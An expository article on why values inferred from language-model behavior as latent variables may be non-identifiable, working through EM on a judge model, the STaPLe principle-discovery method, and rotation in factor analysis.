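# Non-identifiability of values inferred as latent variables from model behavior

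## Values as hidden variables, and when data can pin them down

A statistical model is non-identifiable when two or more settings of its parameters give every possible observation the same probability, so no amount of that kind of data can decide between them. This problem can arise when researchers describe an AI system's behavior in terms of its values, as they often do. A value here is a hidden tendency to favor some outcomes or acts over others, which researchers posit to explain behavior across many situations. Because they can't observe values, they infer them from behavior, such as which of two answers a language model prefers, when it admits uncertainty, and what it refuses to do. They then report the fitted values as a list or a profile. Sometimes the behavior supports only that list, but sometimes a quite different list would fit exactly as well, and the fitting procedure doesn't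 reveal this.

Psychometricians, who infer abilities and personality traits from test answers, faced the same problem long before language models existed. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from them and from statisticians.

### Latent variable models

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes and that researchers infer from the pattern it should produce in the data. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, set out the standard notation: x for the observation, z for the latent variable, θ for the parameters. The model first draws z and then draws x given z. Since z is out of sight, the probability of the behavior alone is a sum over everything z could have been:

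p(x | θ) = Σ_z p(z | θ) · p(x | z, θ)

The data constrain θ only through this sum, called the marginal likelihood. Once θ is known, Bayes's rule gives p(z | x, θ), the probability of each hidden state given the observed data. A discrete z sorts observations into clusters, as Kim and colleagues note, and a continuous z places them in a space of fewer dimensions. Studies of values use both discrete z, for hidden types of judge, and continuous z, for positions on dimensions such as caution or candor.

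A small example will serve throughout. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, compares pairs of responses, one from system A and one from system B, and picks A 60% of the time. Suppose that on each pair the judge either attends, with probability η, or tosses a fair coin. When attending, the judge picks the better response, and A is the better one with probability μ. The hidden variable z is whether the judge attended to a given pair. The sum has two terms:

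P(judge picks A) = ημ + (1 − η)/2

The model comes from *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), which uses it to tell careful from careless feedback among chatbot users. Cai and Li write the formula in the equivalent form 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). They treat η as a latent variable that differs from user to user, but for a single judge it is simpler to treat η and μ as the two parameters. Here μ describes what the judge's standards favor and η describes how reliably those standards turn into choices, which is a small example of a wider distinction between values and the behavior they produce.

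### The expectation-maximization algorithm

The usual way to fit such a model is expectation-maximization, or EM, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, named and put in general form. Maximizing the marginal likelihood directly is awkward because the sum sits inside a logarithm. If z were visible, the job would often be easy. EM therefore alternates between two steps:

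- The E-step takes the current parameters θₜ and computes the probability of each hidden state given the data. With these probabilities it forms Q(θ | θₜ), the expected value of log p(x, z | θ).
- The M-step picks as θₜ₊₁ the θ that makes Q largest.

Suppose there are 100 labels, 60 for A and 40 for B, and EM starts from η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. At these values, the probability that the judge attended to any given pair is 0.5, so the E-step assigns 30 of the A labels and 20 of the B labels to attention. The M-step uses these expected counts as if they had been observed, which gives η = 50/100 = 0.5 and μ = 30/50 = 0.6. In the second round, the E-step assigns 32.7 A labels and 17.8 B labels to attention, and the M-step gives η = 0.505 and μ = 0.648. The log-likelihood rises from −69.31 at the start to −67.81 after one round, and approaches −67.30 with further rounds.

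It can never fall, and the reason takes only a few lines. By the definition of conditional probability, log p(x | θ) = log p(x, z | θ) − log p(z | x, θ). Average both sides over z, using the probabilities from the E-step. The left side does not contain z and stays as it is, so

log p(x | θ) = Q(θ | θₜ) − H(θ | θₜ)

where H is the average of log p(z | x, θ). The M-step cannot lower Q, since θₜ itself was among the candidates. And H is largest at θ = θₜ, by Jensen's inequality, so any move away from θₜ can only lower H or leave it level. Q does not fall, H does not rise, and their difference cannot fall.

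EM guarantees only that the likelihood never decreases from one iteration to the next, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that approximating either step can break this guarantee. The same textbook warns that the starting point matters, because EM may stop at a local maximum below the best one. A common precaution, described in *Generative Models* (2026), is to run EM from many starting points and keep the run with the highest likelihood. It is also not obvious that the parameters converge when the likelihood does. The 1977 convergence proof contained an error. C. F. Jeff Wu's corrected version, published in 1983, shows that under mild conditions every limit point is a stationary point of the likelihood, where its slope is zero. Statisticians are still working on when the parameters themselves converge, and Noll (2026) studies conditions for this in *Convergence of the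 EM algorithm via proximal techniques*.

### Observational equivalence and the ridge

Two settings θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if p(x | θ) = p(x | θ′) for every possible x. For example, suppose the judge picks A with probability 0.6. The judge may always attend (η = 1), with A better 60% of the time (μ = 0.6). Or the judge may attend to a fifth of the pairs (η = 0.2) and guess on the rest, with A always better (μ = 1), which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Cai and Li use these two settings to show that the parameters of their model can be statistically indistinguishable.

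These are the two ends of a curve. Any η and μ with η(μ − 1/2) = 0.1 predict 60%:

| η (attention) | μ (how often A is better) | Chance of picking A | Chance that the judge attended, given a pick of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0% |

The likelihood has the same maximum value all along a ridge in the square of possible η and μ. The last column of the table shows how this affects the interpretation of the votes. In the top row, every vote for B is a considered judgment, while in the bottom row, every vote for B is a coin toss and the judge's standards never favored B. The same labels therefore support two different descriptions of the judge's values.

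Every point on the ridge is a fixed point of EM. If η and μ already lie on it, the E-step attributes to attention exactly the share of labels that makes the M-step return the same η and μ. The point EM reaches therefore depends on where it starts. From η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 it stops at η = 0.514 and μ = 0.695, from 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.900 and 0.611, and from 0.3 and 0.9 at 0.273 and 0.866. All three runs converge cleanly to the same likelihood. Dempster and colleagues remark that a model's parameters can be identifiable from the complete data, with z visible, but not from the incomplete data, and that EM then converges to one particular point in a ridge of maxima. They also observe that many different complete-data models generate the same incomplete-data model, which here means that many accounts of the hidden values lead to the same record of behavior.

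More labels do not shorten the ridge, along which η still runs from 0.2 to 1, because all the labels enter the likelihood through one number, the share that went to A. A hundred labels fix that share to within about ten percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one, so adding labels only narrows the band of plausible settings around the ridge.

### Grades of identifiability

Under the strict definition, a model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the observed data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, stress that identifiability is judged as if this distribution were known exactly, from infinitely many observations. Estimation comes afterwards, and it cannot succeed if the parameters are not identifiable.

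Hardly any latent variable model passes the strict test, but some failures matter much more than others. The mildest is relabeling. A model with r hidden classes has r! equivalent numberings of them, so swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" changes nothing of substance. Statisticians call such a model identifiable up to relabeling and mostly use it anyway. Other models are identifiable only up to rotation, a change of the axes of the latent space that leaves every prediction the same. This is a more serious problem because researchers name and interpret the axes.

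Allman and colleagues also define local identifiability, which asks only that a setting have no equivalents in its immediate neighborhood. Under regularity conditions it holds exactly when the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction, has an inverse. For the judge it has none. The matrix is a multiple of

[ (μ − 1/2)²  η(μ − 1/2) ; η(μ − 1/2)  η² ]

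and its determinant is zero everywhere. The direction without curvature is the direction of the ridge.

A model can fail all these tests and still be partially identifiable, meaning that the data fix some functions of the parameters or confine the parameters to a range. A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent settings. By that standard, the judge's labels identify the product η(μ − 1/2), which is 0.1, and the fact that A is better more often than not. They also show that attention, η, is at least 0.2 and that μ is at least 0.6. These ranges are much narrower when the judge's choices are lopsided than when they are nearly tied. If the judge had picked A 95% of the time, the product would be 0.45, so η would have to be at least 0.9 and μ at least 0.95.

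Generic identifiability means that the parameters are identifiable for almost all values, with exceptions that fill no volume in the parameter space. For example, suppose one hidden trait, say caution, drives how often a language model hedges, asks for clarification and declines to guess, and researchers measure all three behaviors across many models. Let ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ be the loadings, which measure how strongly the trait shows in each behavior. With everything in standard units, the correlation between two behaviors is the product of their loadings. If the correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then ρ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so ρ₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, and the other two follow. The correlations therefore determine all three loadings up to a shared change of sign. But if ρ₃ is exactly zero, two of the correlations vanish and only the product ρ₁ρ₂ remains, so many different pairs of ρ₁ and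 ρ₂ fit the data equally well.

An exact zero has no chance of occurring by accident, so Allman and colleagues regard generic identifiability as generally sufficient for data analysis. But near-zeros are common. *Latent tree models* (2017), which covers models of this family, cautions that when some variables depend only weakly on the others, estimation may become difficult and the standard large-sample theory breaks down. Unlike a generically identifiable model, the judge model is non-identifiable for almost all parameter values, and the labels determine both parameters only if the judge always picks A or always picks B.

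Authors do not always say which grade of identifiability they mean, so when a paper on recovered values says only that its model is identifiable, the word could mean any of them. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) explicitly uses "identifiable" to mean "generically identifiable up to label swapping".

### Three troubles that look similar

Parameters can also be uncertain because the data are too few or too noisy, and more measurements of the same kind fix this. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), writing about models in systems biology in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call this practical non-identifiability. They distinguish it from structural non-identifiability, which comes from the model and what it lets researchers observe. Practical identifiability still has no universally accepted definition, according to *A Systematic Computational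 Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025). Wieland and colleagues count parameters as practically identifiable when their confidence intervals are finite, and they recommend testing this with the profile likelihood. This method fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and measures how much worse the fit gets.

The judge example shows both structural and practical non-identifiability on one likelihood profile. For any η between 0.2 and 1, some μ reproduces the 60% exactly, so the profile is flat there. More labels won't change that, so the non-identifiability in this range is structural. Below 0.2, the fit gets worse. At η = 0.1 the model can reach 55% at most. With 100 labels, this lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.5, too little to exclude η = 0.1 at the usual 95% cutoff of 1.92. With 1,000 labels at the same 60%,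 the drop is 5.1, which is enough to exclude it, so the non-identifiability at η = 0.1 was practical.

A misspecified model is wrong about how the data arise, whether or not its parameters are unique. Suppose an inattentive judge picks whichever response comes first instead of tossing a coin, and A always comes first. The chance of picking A is then ημ + (1 − η), and the settings that give 60% lie on a different curve, η(1 − μ) = 0.4. At one end of this curve, the judge attends to 40% of the pairs and B is better every time. The conclusion that A is better more often than not, which had looked safe, therefore depended on the coin-toss assumption. Counting A and B labels cannot reveal the mistake, since either model can match any percentage above one half. A misspecified model can also have a unique answer. Cai and Li generated users whose attentiveness varied continuously around a low and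 a high cluster, then fitted a model that allowed only two exact levels. EM found the two clusters, which were a usable simplification even though the model could not express the full distribution.

An inferior stopping point is a failure of the search. For example, if EM for the judge starts at μ = 0, μ stays there, no A label can ever count as attentive, and η shrinks towards zero. The log-likelihood of the 100 labels then ends at −69.31 instead of −67.30. Restarting elsewhere reveals the problem, because another run scores higher. On a ridge, the runs end at different parameters with equal scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer one run. A researcher who reports only the top-scoring run discards the evidence of the ridge. Keeping all the runs is an easy way to detect one, and Wieland and colleagues cite a method that does this systematically, by running many fits and checking whether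 the final estimates trace out a curve or surface. Allman and colleagues caution that restarts give a reliable count of the solutions only if one already knows that the number is finite.

### What removes the judge's ambiguity

Since more labels of the same kind cannot help, identification requires a new kind of measurement or an identifying assumption, which is a restriction that rules out all but one of the equivalent explanations. Cai and Li use both. Part of their solution is to take the two responses from different language models, one stronger than the other, so that attentive users should lean towards the stronger. If both came from the same model, μ would be 1/2 and η(μ − 1/2) would be zero for every η, so the labels would carry no information about attention.

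That still leaves the ridge, so Cai and Li add a term to the M-step that expresses prior knowledge about μ. If μ is known to be no greater than 0.7, for example, a penalty on larger values excludes the solution μ = 1, η = 0.2. For a single judge, though, this only shortens the ridge, because every η from 0.5 to 1 still fits the data. A smooth prior does select one point on the ridge, but the choice comes from the prior rather than the data. In one simulation, Cai and Li give μ a Beta(8, 2) prior, which peaks at 0.875. With that prior, the estimate for the lone judge with 60% for A would be μ = 0.875 and η = 0.27 however many labels were collected, even if the judge attended to every pair. Wieland and colleagues warn more generally that informative priors mask a structural non-identifiability, and that only real outside knowledge justifies them.

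For most of their analysis, Cai and Li make the stronger assumption that μ is known and the same for all users. They propose to estimate it from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts. This is a new kind of measurement, and it works because it assumes the experts are attentive. Its precision depends on the gap between the two models. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.07, and an estimate that is too high by that much would cut the inferred η from 1 to 0.59. Such an error has less effect when the gap is wider. In their simulations, the accuracy of identifying attentive users rose steadily as μ went from 0.6 to 0.9.

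They also prove that EM can recover an unknown common μ, given many users with many labels each. This relies on the assumed shape of the distribution of attentiveness. If that distribution is a Beta, it extends up to full attention, so the most attentive users pick A at a rate close to μ. A wrong μ would stretch or squeeze the distribution into something that is no longer a Beta. In their other example, which has just two levels of attentiveness, different values of μ can fit the data equally well. One of their simulations, which was given the true μ, uses levels of 0.4 and 0.98 with μ = 0.8, so the two groups of users pick A 62% and 79.4% of the time. Levels of 0.24 and 0.588 with μ = 1 give the same percentages.

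Cai and Li acknowledge that the system is generally unidentifiable when μ differs freely from user to user. They suggest grouping users who ask about similar things and assuming one μ per group, or estimating each user's μ with a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses. In a simulation of 5,000 users in two known groups, the EM estimates of μ started at 0.51 for both groups and moved towards the true values of 0.6 and 0.9.

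Much of this doesn't matter for the practical goal of discarding careless users before training a language model on the remaining labels. In simulation, a rough prior on μ worked about as well as the true value for picking out attentive users. If all users share one μ above 1/2, the ridge leaves their order identifiable, though not their levels of attentiveness, because whoever picks A more often is more attentive whatever μ is. The users were simulated, with a reward model as the fully attentive judge, so the results test the inference and not whether people behave as the formula assumes. With two very unequal models (μ = 0.98), discarding the lowest-ranked users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 58% to 64%, against 67% for a filter based on the users' true attentiveness. The design reached its limit with two copies of the same model, where the win rate was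 59% with or without the filter, while the filter based on true attentiveness still reached 67%.

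## How expectation-maximization extracts principles from a language model

In the judge example, the hidden variable had only two states, attending and guessing, but a hidden variable can also be a piece of text. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, look for the principles that lead a language model from its first answer to a better one. A principle here is a value written as a phrase or sentence, such as "Conciseness and Clarity". Their method, Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), uses EM both to find the principles and to train the model to apply them. Constitutional AI, an earlier method, trains a model to follow a list of principles (a constitution) that people write and amend as new failures appear. Ramji and colleagues want the model to supply the list instead.

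### The likelihood of a reference answer

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the model's first response y₁, and a reference response y\*, which comes from an existing dataset and serves as the target. The principle z and the revised response y₂ are hidden. The likelihood of the reference is a sum over both:

p(y\* | x, y₁) = Σ_{y₂} Σ_z p(y\* | x, y₁, z, y₂) · p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ)

The first factor is a fixed "validator" that scores how well a revision matches the reference. The second is the language model, with parameters θ, which generates a principle and the revision.

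To raise this likelihood, one needs its gradient with respect to θ. Only the second factor contains θ, so

∇ log p(y\* | x, y₁) = Σ_{y₂} Σ_z [p(y\* | x, y₁, z, y₂) / p(y\* | x, y₁)] · ∇p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ)

Replacing ∇p with p · ∇log p turns the weights into the posterior probability of each pair of principle and revision, given the reference:

∇ log p(y\* | x, y₁) = E[∇ log p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ)], with the average taken over p(y₂, z | x, y₁, y\*)

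Training should make the model more likely to produce the principles and revisions that probably led to the reference. The same gradient appears in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), where the hidden variable is the reasoning behind an answer.

### One round of STaPLe

An exact posterior would require a sum over all possible texts, so Ramji and colleagues approximate it by sampling. The E-step runs as follows for each prompt:

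1. The model writes a first answer. If this is already close enough to the reference, the algorithm goes on to the next prompt.
2. Otherwise, a second prompt shows the model its answer beside the reference and asks for a high-level principle that would make the one more like the other. The researchers sample 16 proposals.
3. For each proposal, the model criticizes its first answer in the light of that principle and then rewrites it. The reference does not appear in either of these prompts.
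4. The algorithm keeps the revision closest to the reference, together with its principle, as long as it is closer than the first answer was. If none of the 16 is closer, the algorithm drops the prompt.

The measure of closeness is Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. The cutoff in the first step is 0.4. Rouge-L measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. If the reference is "Take the pill with food", the answer "Swallow the tablet at mealtimes" scores 0.2 and "Take the pill without food" scores 0.8.

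In the M-step, the researchers fine-tune the model on the trajectories they kept, leaving out the critiques. Each trajectory consists of a prompt, a first answer, a principle and a revision. Without help, the fine-tuned model then answers a prompt and, if it identifies a need for improvement, names a principle and revises the answer. The next round starts with this model and new prompts.

Since both steps are approximate and the data change between rounds, EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls does not apply. The approximation also hides ambiguity about which principle fits a prompt. In the mathematical description, the sampler accepts each pair with a probability that depends on how much the revision improved, so several principles could be kept for one prompt. However, the algorithm that Ramji and colleagues run keeps only the best of the 16. If "Conciseness" narrowly beats "Directness",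 the training data contain only "Conciseness" for that prompt.

### From thousands of principles to a short constitution

The E-step produces thousands of different principles, too many for anyone to read. To shorten the list, Ramji and colleagues turn each principle into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places phrases of similar meaning near each other. A clustering algorithm then merges neighboring groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen distance. Each group's medoid, the principle with the smallest total distance to the others, replaces the other members in the training data. The list of medoids is the constitution.

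Ramji and colleagues compare clustering the sampled principles to posterior regularization, which finds the distribution closest to the original posterior that satisfies a given constraint. Here the constraint is that only the cluster representatives may have nonzero probability. The exact solution multiplies the posterior by a penalty, exp(−λg(z)), where g(z) marks the principles to be excluded. They consider that solving for λ in a large network would take too much computation, and suggest that clustering does an equivalent job.

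The two operations can give different results. Suppose the posterior for one prompt gives "Be brief" a probability of 0.6, "Conciseness" 0.1 and "Empathy" 0.3, and that "Conciseness" represents a cluster containing the first two. Posterior regularization deletes "Be brief" and rescales the rest, which gives "Conciseness" 0.25 and "Empathy" 0.75. Clustering adds the 0.6 to "Conciseness", which gives it 0.7 and leaves "Empathy" at 0.3. Clustering seems more sensible because "Be brief" and "Conciseness" mean much the same thing, but it relies on the embedding model to identify which phrases have similar meanings.

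The revisions stay as they were. A revision that the model wrote to satisfy "Be brief" goes into fine-tuning under the label "Conciseness".

### Models, data and results

Ramji and colleagues tested three small models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). They drew prompts and references in equal parts from four public datasets, two containing human or AI preferences between chatbot answers, one containing summaries and one containing factual questions. The first of four rounds used 50,000 prompts and yielded 24,100 to 30,900 trajectories per model. Each later round used 10,000 new prompts and yielded 5,200 to 7,100 trajectories per model.

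They report three main measures. MT-Bench gives answers in two-turn conversations a score out of 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge model prefers the answer to a fixed competitor's, corrected for length. The third measure uses the prompts of IFEval, a test of instruction-following, but replaces its usual scoring with a judge model. The judge decides whether the new answer or the original model's answer better reflects the principle the trained model named, so a model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time.

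In its best round, each model gained between 8.7 and 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 0.3 on average on MT-Bench, and won 69% to 73% of the IFEval comparisons, 19 to 23 points above the baseline. Llama and Granite mostly peaked before the last round. The scores after round four were:

| Model | Version | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | IFEval, principle-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 7.46 | 26.9 | 50% (baseline) |
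| | Revisions without principles | 7.56 | 31.8 | 62.3% |
| | STaPLe | 7.71 | 33.4 | 68.9% |
| | STaPLe with clustering | 7.70 | 34.9 | 69.1% |
| Granite | Original | 7.83 | 30.2 | 50% (baseline) |
| | Revisions without principles | 7.96 | 35.6 | 62.1% |
| | STaPLe | 8.04 | 38.4 | 67.6% |
| | STaPLe with clustering | 8.03 | 38.8 | 68.4% |
| Qwen | Original | 6.83 | 30.4 | 50% (baseline) |
| | Revisions without principles | 7.14 | 37.8 | 68.4% |
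| | STaPLe | 7.24 | 40.2 | 73.4% |
| | STaPLe with clustering | 7.22 | 39.9 | 72.1% |

The "revisions without principles" version is trained on the selected revisions but never names a principle. Its scores show that much of the improvement, even in following principles, comes from the revisions alone. The fairest comparison is the first round, when both versions were trained on revisions by the same original model. AlpacaEval scores rose by 2.2 to 4.1 points without principles and by 5.3 to 6.9 points with them. By round four, the advantage of naming principles had shrunk to between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

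Clustering made little difference to the scores. The printed constitutions have 29 entries for Llama, 35 for Granite and 49 for Qwen. Granite's most frequent entries are "Clarity and Conciseness" and "Empathy and Compassion", and Llama's are "Conciseness and Clarity" and "Empathy and Emotional Validation". In Qwen's list, 22 entries contain "clarity" or "clarify". Some entries plainly come from particular topics in the data, such as Granite's "Recipe Variety" and its advice to emphasize "the pet's natural habitat and behavior".

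By round four, the constitutions were at most about half as long as in round one, and a smaller share of trajectories contained a new principle. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that each model converges to a stable set. Part of the shrinkage could come from having about a fifth as many trajectories to cluster in the later rounds. New principles would also become rarer as more had already been seen, even if the model never changed. A stable set also need not be the only possible one, since the EM runs for the judge all converged, each to a different point on the ridge.

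### What the objective rewards

In practice, the validator compares only the revision with the reference and ignores the principle. The sum over z can then go inside:

p(y\* | x, y₁) = Σ_{y₂} p(y\* | y₂) · p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ), where p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) = Σ_z p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ)

The likelihood sums over the principles z that the model could name before revising, so it depends only on how often the model writes each revision. Two models that produce the same revisions equally often have the same likelihood, whatever their principles. Ramji and colleagues also sum over z when they prove that their method is equivalent to a form of self-play. The reward in that version is the revision's gain in similarity over the first answer, which does not include z.

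For example, suppose we run STaPLe twice on the same model, wording the request for a principle differently each time. With the first wording, the model proposes "Conciseness" for 75% of prompts and "Empathy" for 25%. With the second, the percentages are reversed. If either principle leads to a successful revision 60% of the time, the successful trajectories have the same 75–25 split as the proposals, and the M-step trains the model to reproduce that split. The two resulting models revise equally well and have equal likelihoods, but the top principle in the constitution is "Conciseness" after the first run and "Empathy" after the second.

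*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a pretrained language model is so flexible that the classical conditions for identifiability generally fail. Many decompositions produce the same output distribution, so the task becomes choosing a useful one.

In STaPLe, the researchers' choices help determine which wording survives. They request a "high-level" principle, which discourages specific ones. The similarity measure determines which of the 16 revisions is selected, the embedding model determines which principles count as near-synonyms, and the distance threshold determines how many remain. Ramji and colleagues set the threshold by hand after looking at the clusters and ensured at least 30 clusters in each of the first three rounds, so they partly decided the constitution's length.

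They varied some of these choices and found similar scores each time. Using the most common principle in each cluster instead of the medoid changed the round-four AlpacaEval scores by at most 1.5 points. Replacing Rouge-L with the judgment of another language model, Phi-4, changed the round-three scores by at most 1 point. An automatic search for better thresholds lowered Granite's threshold from 5.0 to 4.2 in the third round, and its AlpacaEval score went from 39.4 to 39.2. These comparisons show that the performance is robust, but they also suggest that the scores would be of little help in choosing between the constitutions that different settings produce.

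It is unknown whether those constitutions differ much, because Ramji and colleagues print only one per model and do not compare the sets of principles across settings or random seeds. The clustering is deterministic, but the principles that go into it are random samples, so a second run would cluster different principles. Without a second run, we cannot tell how much of the difference between the Granite and Llama lists reflects the two models and how much would appear between two runs of Granite. In their ethics statement, Ramji and colleagues suggest making several candidate constitutions with different thresholds or ways of choosing representatives, then letting human reviewers pick and edit the best. This is a reasonable way to choose a training target, but it would not determine which list describes the model.

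A principle could also improve a revision by containing the answer. The request for a principle includes the reference, so a "principle" that spelled out the reference would produce an excellent revision. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the unconstrained objective prevents this. They argue that the wording of the request discourages exact copying, and they point out that the clustered version performs about as well. The second argument is only partly convincing. A few dozen short labels cannot contain thousands of answers, so the trained model evidently does not need principles that contain them. But clustering takes place after the algorithm has chosen the revisions, so any revision that benefited from a leaked answer stays in the training data, paired with a label that no longer shows the leak.

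In mathematics, seeing the correct answer can change what a model writes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning that models wrote with and without access to the answer. The share of texts that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning was 20.8 percentage points higher when models could see it. Models trained on those texts stated the answer early in 48.7% of their own solutions, compared with 36.5% for models trained on reasoning written without it. Leakage in STaPLe is probably milder, because a short label has much less room for an answer than a page of reasoning.

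Even without a leak, the label may not describe what improved. In one published example, the prompt asks Granite to rewrite a passage about the European Central Bank without alarmism and to include the words "ink" and "memoirs". The first answer leaves out both words. The model then generates the principle "Urgency and Action Steps", and its revision includes both words. "Follow the user's instructions" would better describe that correction. Because the model also has the prompt when it revises, many other labels might have led to the same correction.

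### Useful principles and principles already held

A principle is useful to a model if naming it leads to better revisions, but the model already held it only if its ordinary behavior favored what the principle describes before anyone trained it to. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a related distinction from economics between stated preferences, which a model expresses when asked in general terms, and revealed preferences, which appear in its decisions in concrete situations. The principles in STaPLe begin as statements, and whether the model already held them depends on its decisions before that training.

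The comparison with the principle-free version is good evidence that naming principles is useful, but it does not establish that their meaning helps. Shuffling the principles at random between prompts could test this, but Ramji and colleagues do not report such a run. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. When they swapped these steps between mazes, so that the text had nothing to do with the maze at hand, the models performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. *Position* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, with better results from incorrect intermediate steps than from correct ones. In STaPLe, the named principles do have some connection with the text. In 73% to 77% of cases after the first round, a judge model found that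 the revision reflected the named principle better than the first answer did.

A later paper, *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), makes usefulness the explicit goal. It treats a rubric, a set of criteria for grading answers, as a latent variable, and rewards a model for writing rubrics that help a small judge tell better answers from worse ones. The trained model learned to put a problem's expected intermediate results into its criteria, so the judge only had to check for them. Such criteria can be excellent for grading without revealing anything about what the model values. The objective also penalizes rubrics that the untrained model would have been unlikely to write, which helps to select among equally useful ones, much as the prior on μ did for the judge.

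There is some reason to think that STaPLe's principles were also ones the model already held. The model generates them without help from a stronger one and can act on them before any fine-tuning. Ramji and colleagues interpret the many entries in Granite's list that begin with "Emphasize" as a stylistic preference of that model. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining on internet text encodes human values as directions in a model's internal representations, and that a constitution brings them out. If so, a model asked for a principle might well name one it had learned in pretraining.

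STaPLe prompts the model to name what its own answer lacked. "Conciseness" enters the data when the first answer was wordier than the reference. In one published example, Llama exceeded a 300-word limit and then named "Conciseness and Clarity", although in revealed-preference terms it had shown a preference for length. A STaPLe constitution may therefore describe the gap between the model's habits and the reference answers better than it describes the model's values. The constitution should also change with the references. Ramji and colleagues warn that an adversary who substituted a different target would likely obtain drastically different principles.

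The approximate E-step goes further in this direction. The exact posterior weights each principle by p(z | x, y₁; θ), the probability that the model would name it without seeing the reference. This is the closest term in the formula to a measure of whether the model already holds the principle. STaPLe replaces it with p(z | x, y₁, y\*; θ), the probability that the model would name the principle after seeing the reference. Suppose the model would name "Honesty" 30% of the time without the reference and 10% of the time with it, and "Brevity" 1% and 60% of the time. If both lead to equally good revisions, "Honesty" is 30 times as likely as "Brevity" under the exact posterior, but "Brevity" is 6 times as likely as "Honesty" under the approximation.

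The reference also adds information when it is used to select principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which studies models that grade answers, reports that the models' own principles barely improved their grading. Principles that the researchers had filtered for agreement with the correct grades helped more, raising accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another.

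What models say about themselves may not be specific to them either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions that had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. Given the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their behavior better (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still (0.35). STaPLe has models propose principles rather than predict behavior, but a similar comparison between models would suit it. If Llama's constitution predicted Granite's choices as well as Granite's own did, neither constitution would be evidence of values particular to one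 model. This is a real possibility because the top entries in the two constitutions are nearly identical, though the two models also learned from the same four datasets.

Fine-tuning can make a model hold a principle that was at first only useful. By the best round, with no reference in the prompt, the models' revisions reflected the principle they named better than their first answers did in 75% to 83% of cases. The trained models tend to act on these principles when they revise, but the M-step gave them that tendency, so it is not evidence about the values they had before training.

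## Rotation: value dimensions that fit equally well in any orientation

The principles in a STaPLe constitution are separate sentences, but researchers also describe values as continuous dimensions, such as honesty or caution, on which each language model has a position. They usually find these dimensions with factor analysis, a method from psychometrics. It identifies the dimensions only up to rotation, which means that the axes fit the data equally well in any orientation, and researchers would name the values differently depending on the orientation they chose.

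### The factor model and its free angles

Suppose we measure p behaviors in many language models. For each model, x lists its p scores, after subtracting the average score on each behavior. Factor analysis assumes that

x = Λf + ε

Here f lists the model's positions on m latent dimensions. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each behavior and a column for each dimension, and ε is whatever the dimensions leave unexplained. By convention, the positions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The entries of ε are uncorrelated with the positions and with each other, and their variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ. The model then implies

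Cov(x) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Now take any orthogonal matrix T, meaning one with TTᵀ = I. Multiplying by T rotates the axes and may also flip some of them. Replace Λ by ΛT and f by Tᵀf. The two changes cancel:

(ΛT)(Tᵀf) = Λ(TTᵀ)f = Λf

The implied covariance does not change either:

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The new positions still satisfy the convention, since their covariance is TᵀIT = I. If f and ε are Gaussian, the covariance determines the whole distribution of x, so all the rotated versions are observationally equivalent. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the formal result to Anderson and Rubin in 1956 and quotes a later statistician's summary of the problem: if we can rotate the factors freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

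The number of free angles grows quickly with the number of dimensions, m. T has m² entries, and the condition TTᵀ = I imposes m(m + 1)/2 independent constraints, which leaves m(m − 1)/2 angles. That is one angle for two dimensions, ten for five and 45 for ten.

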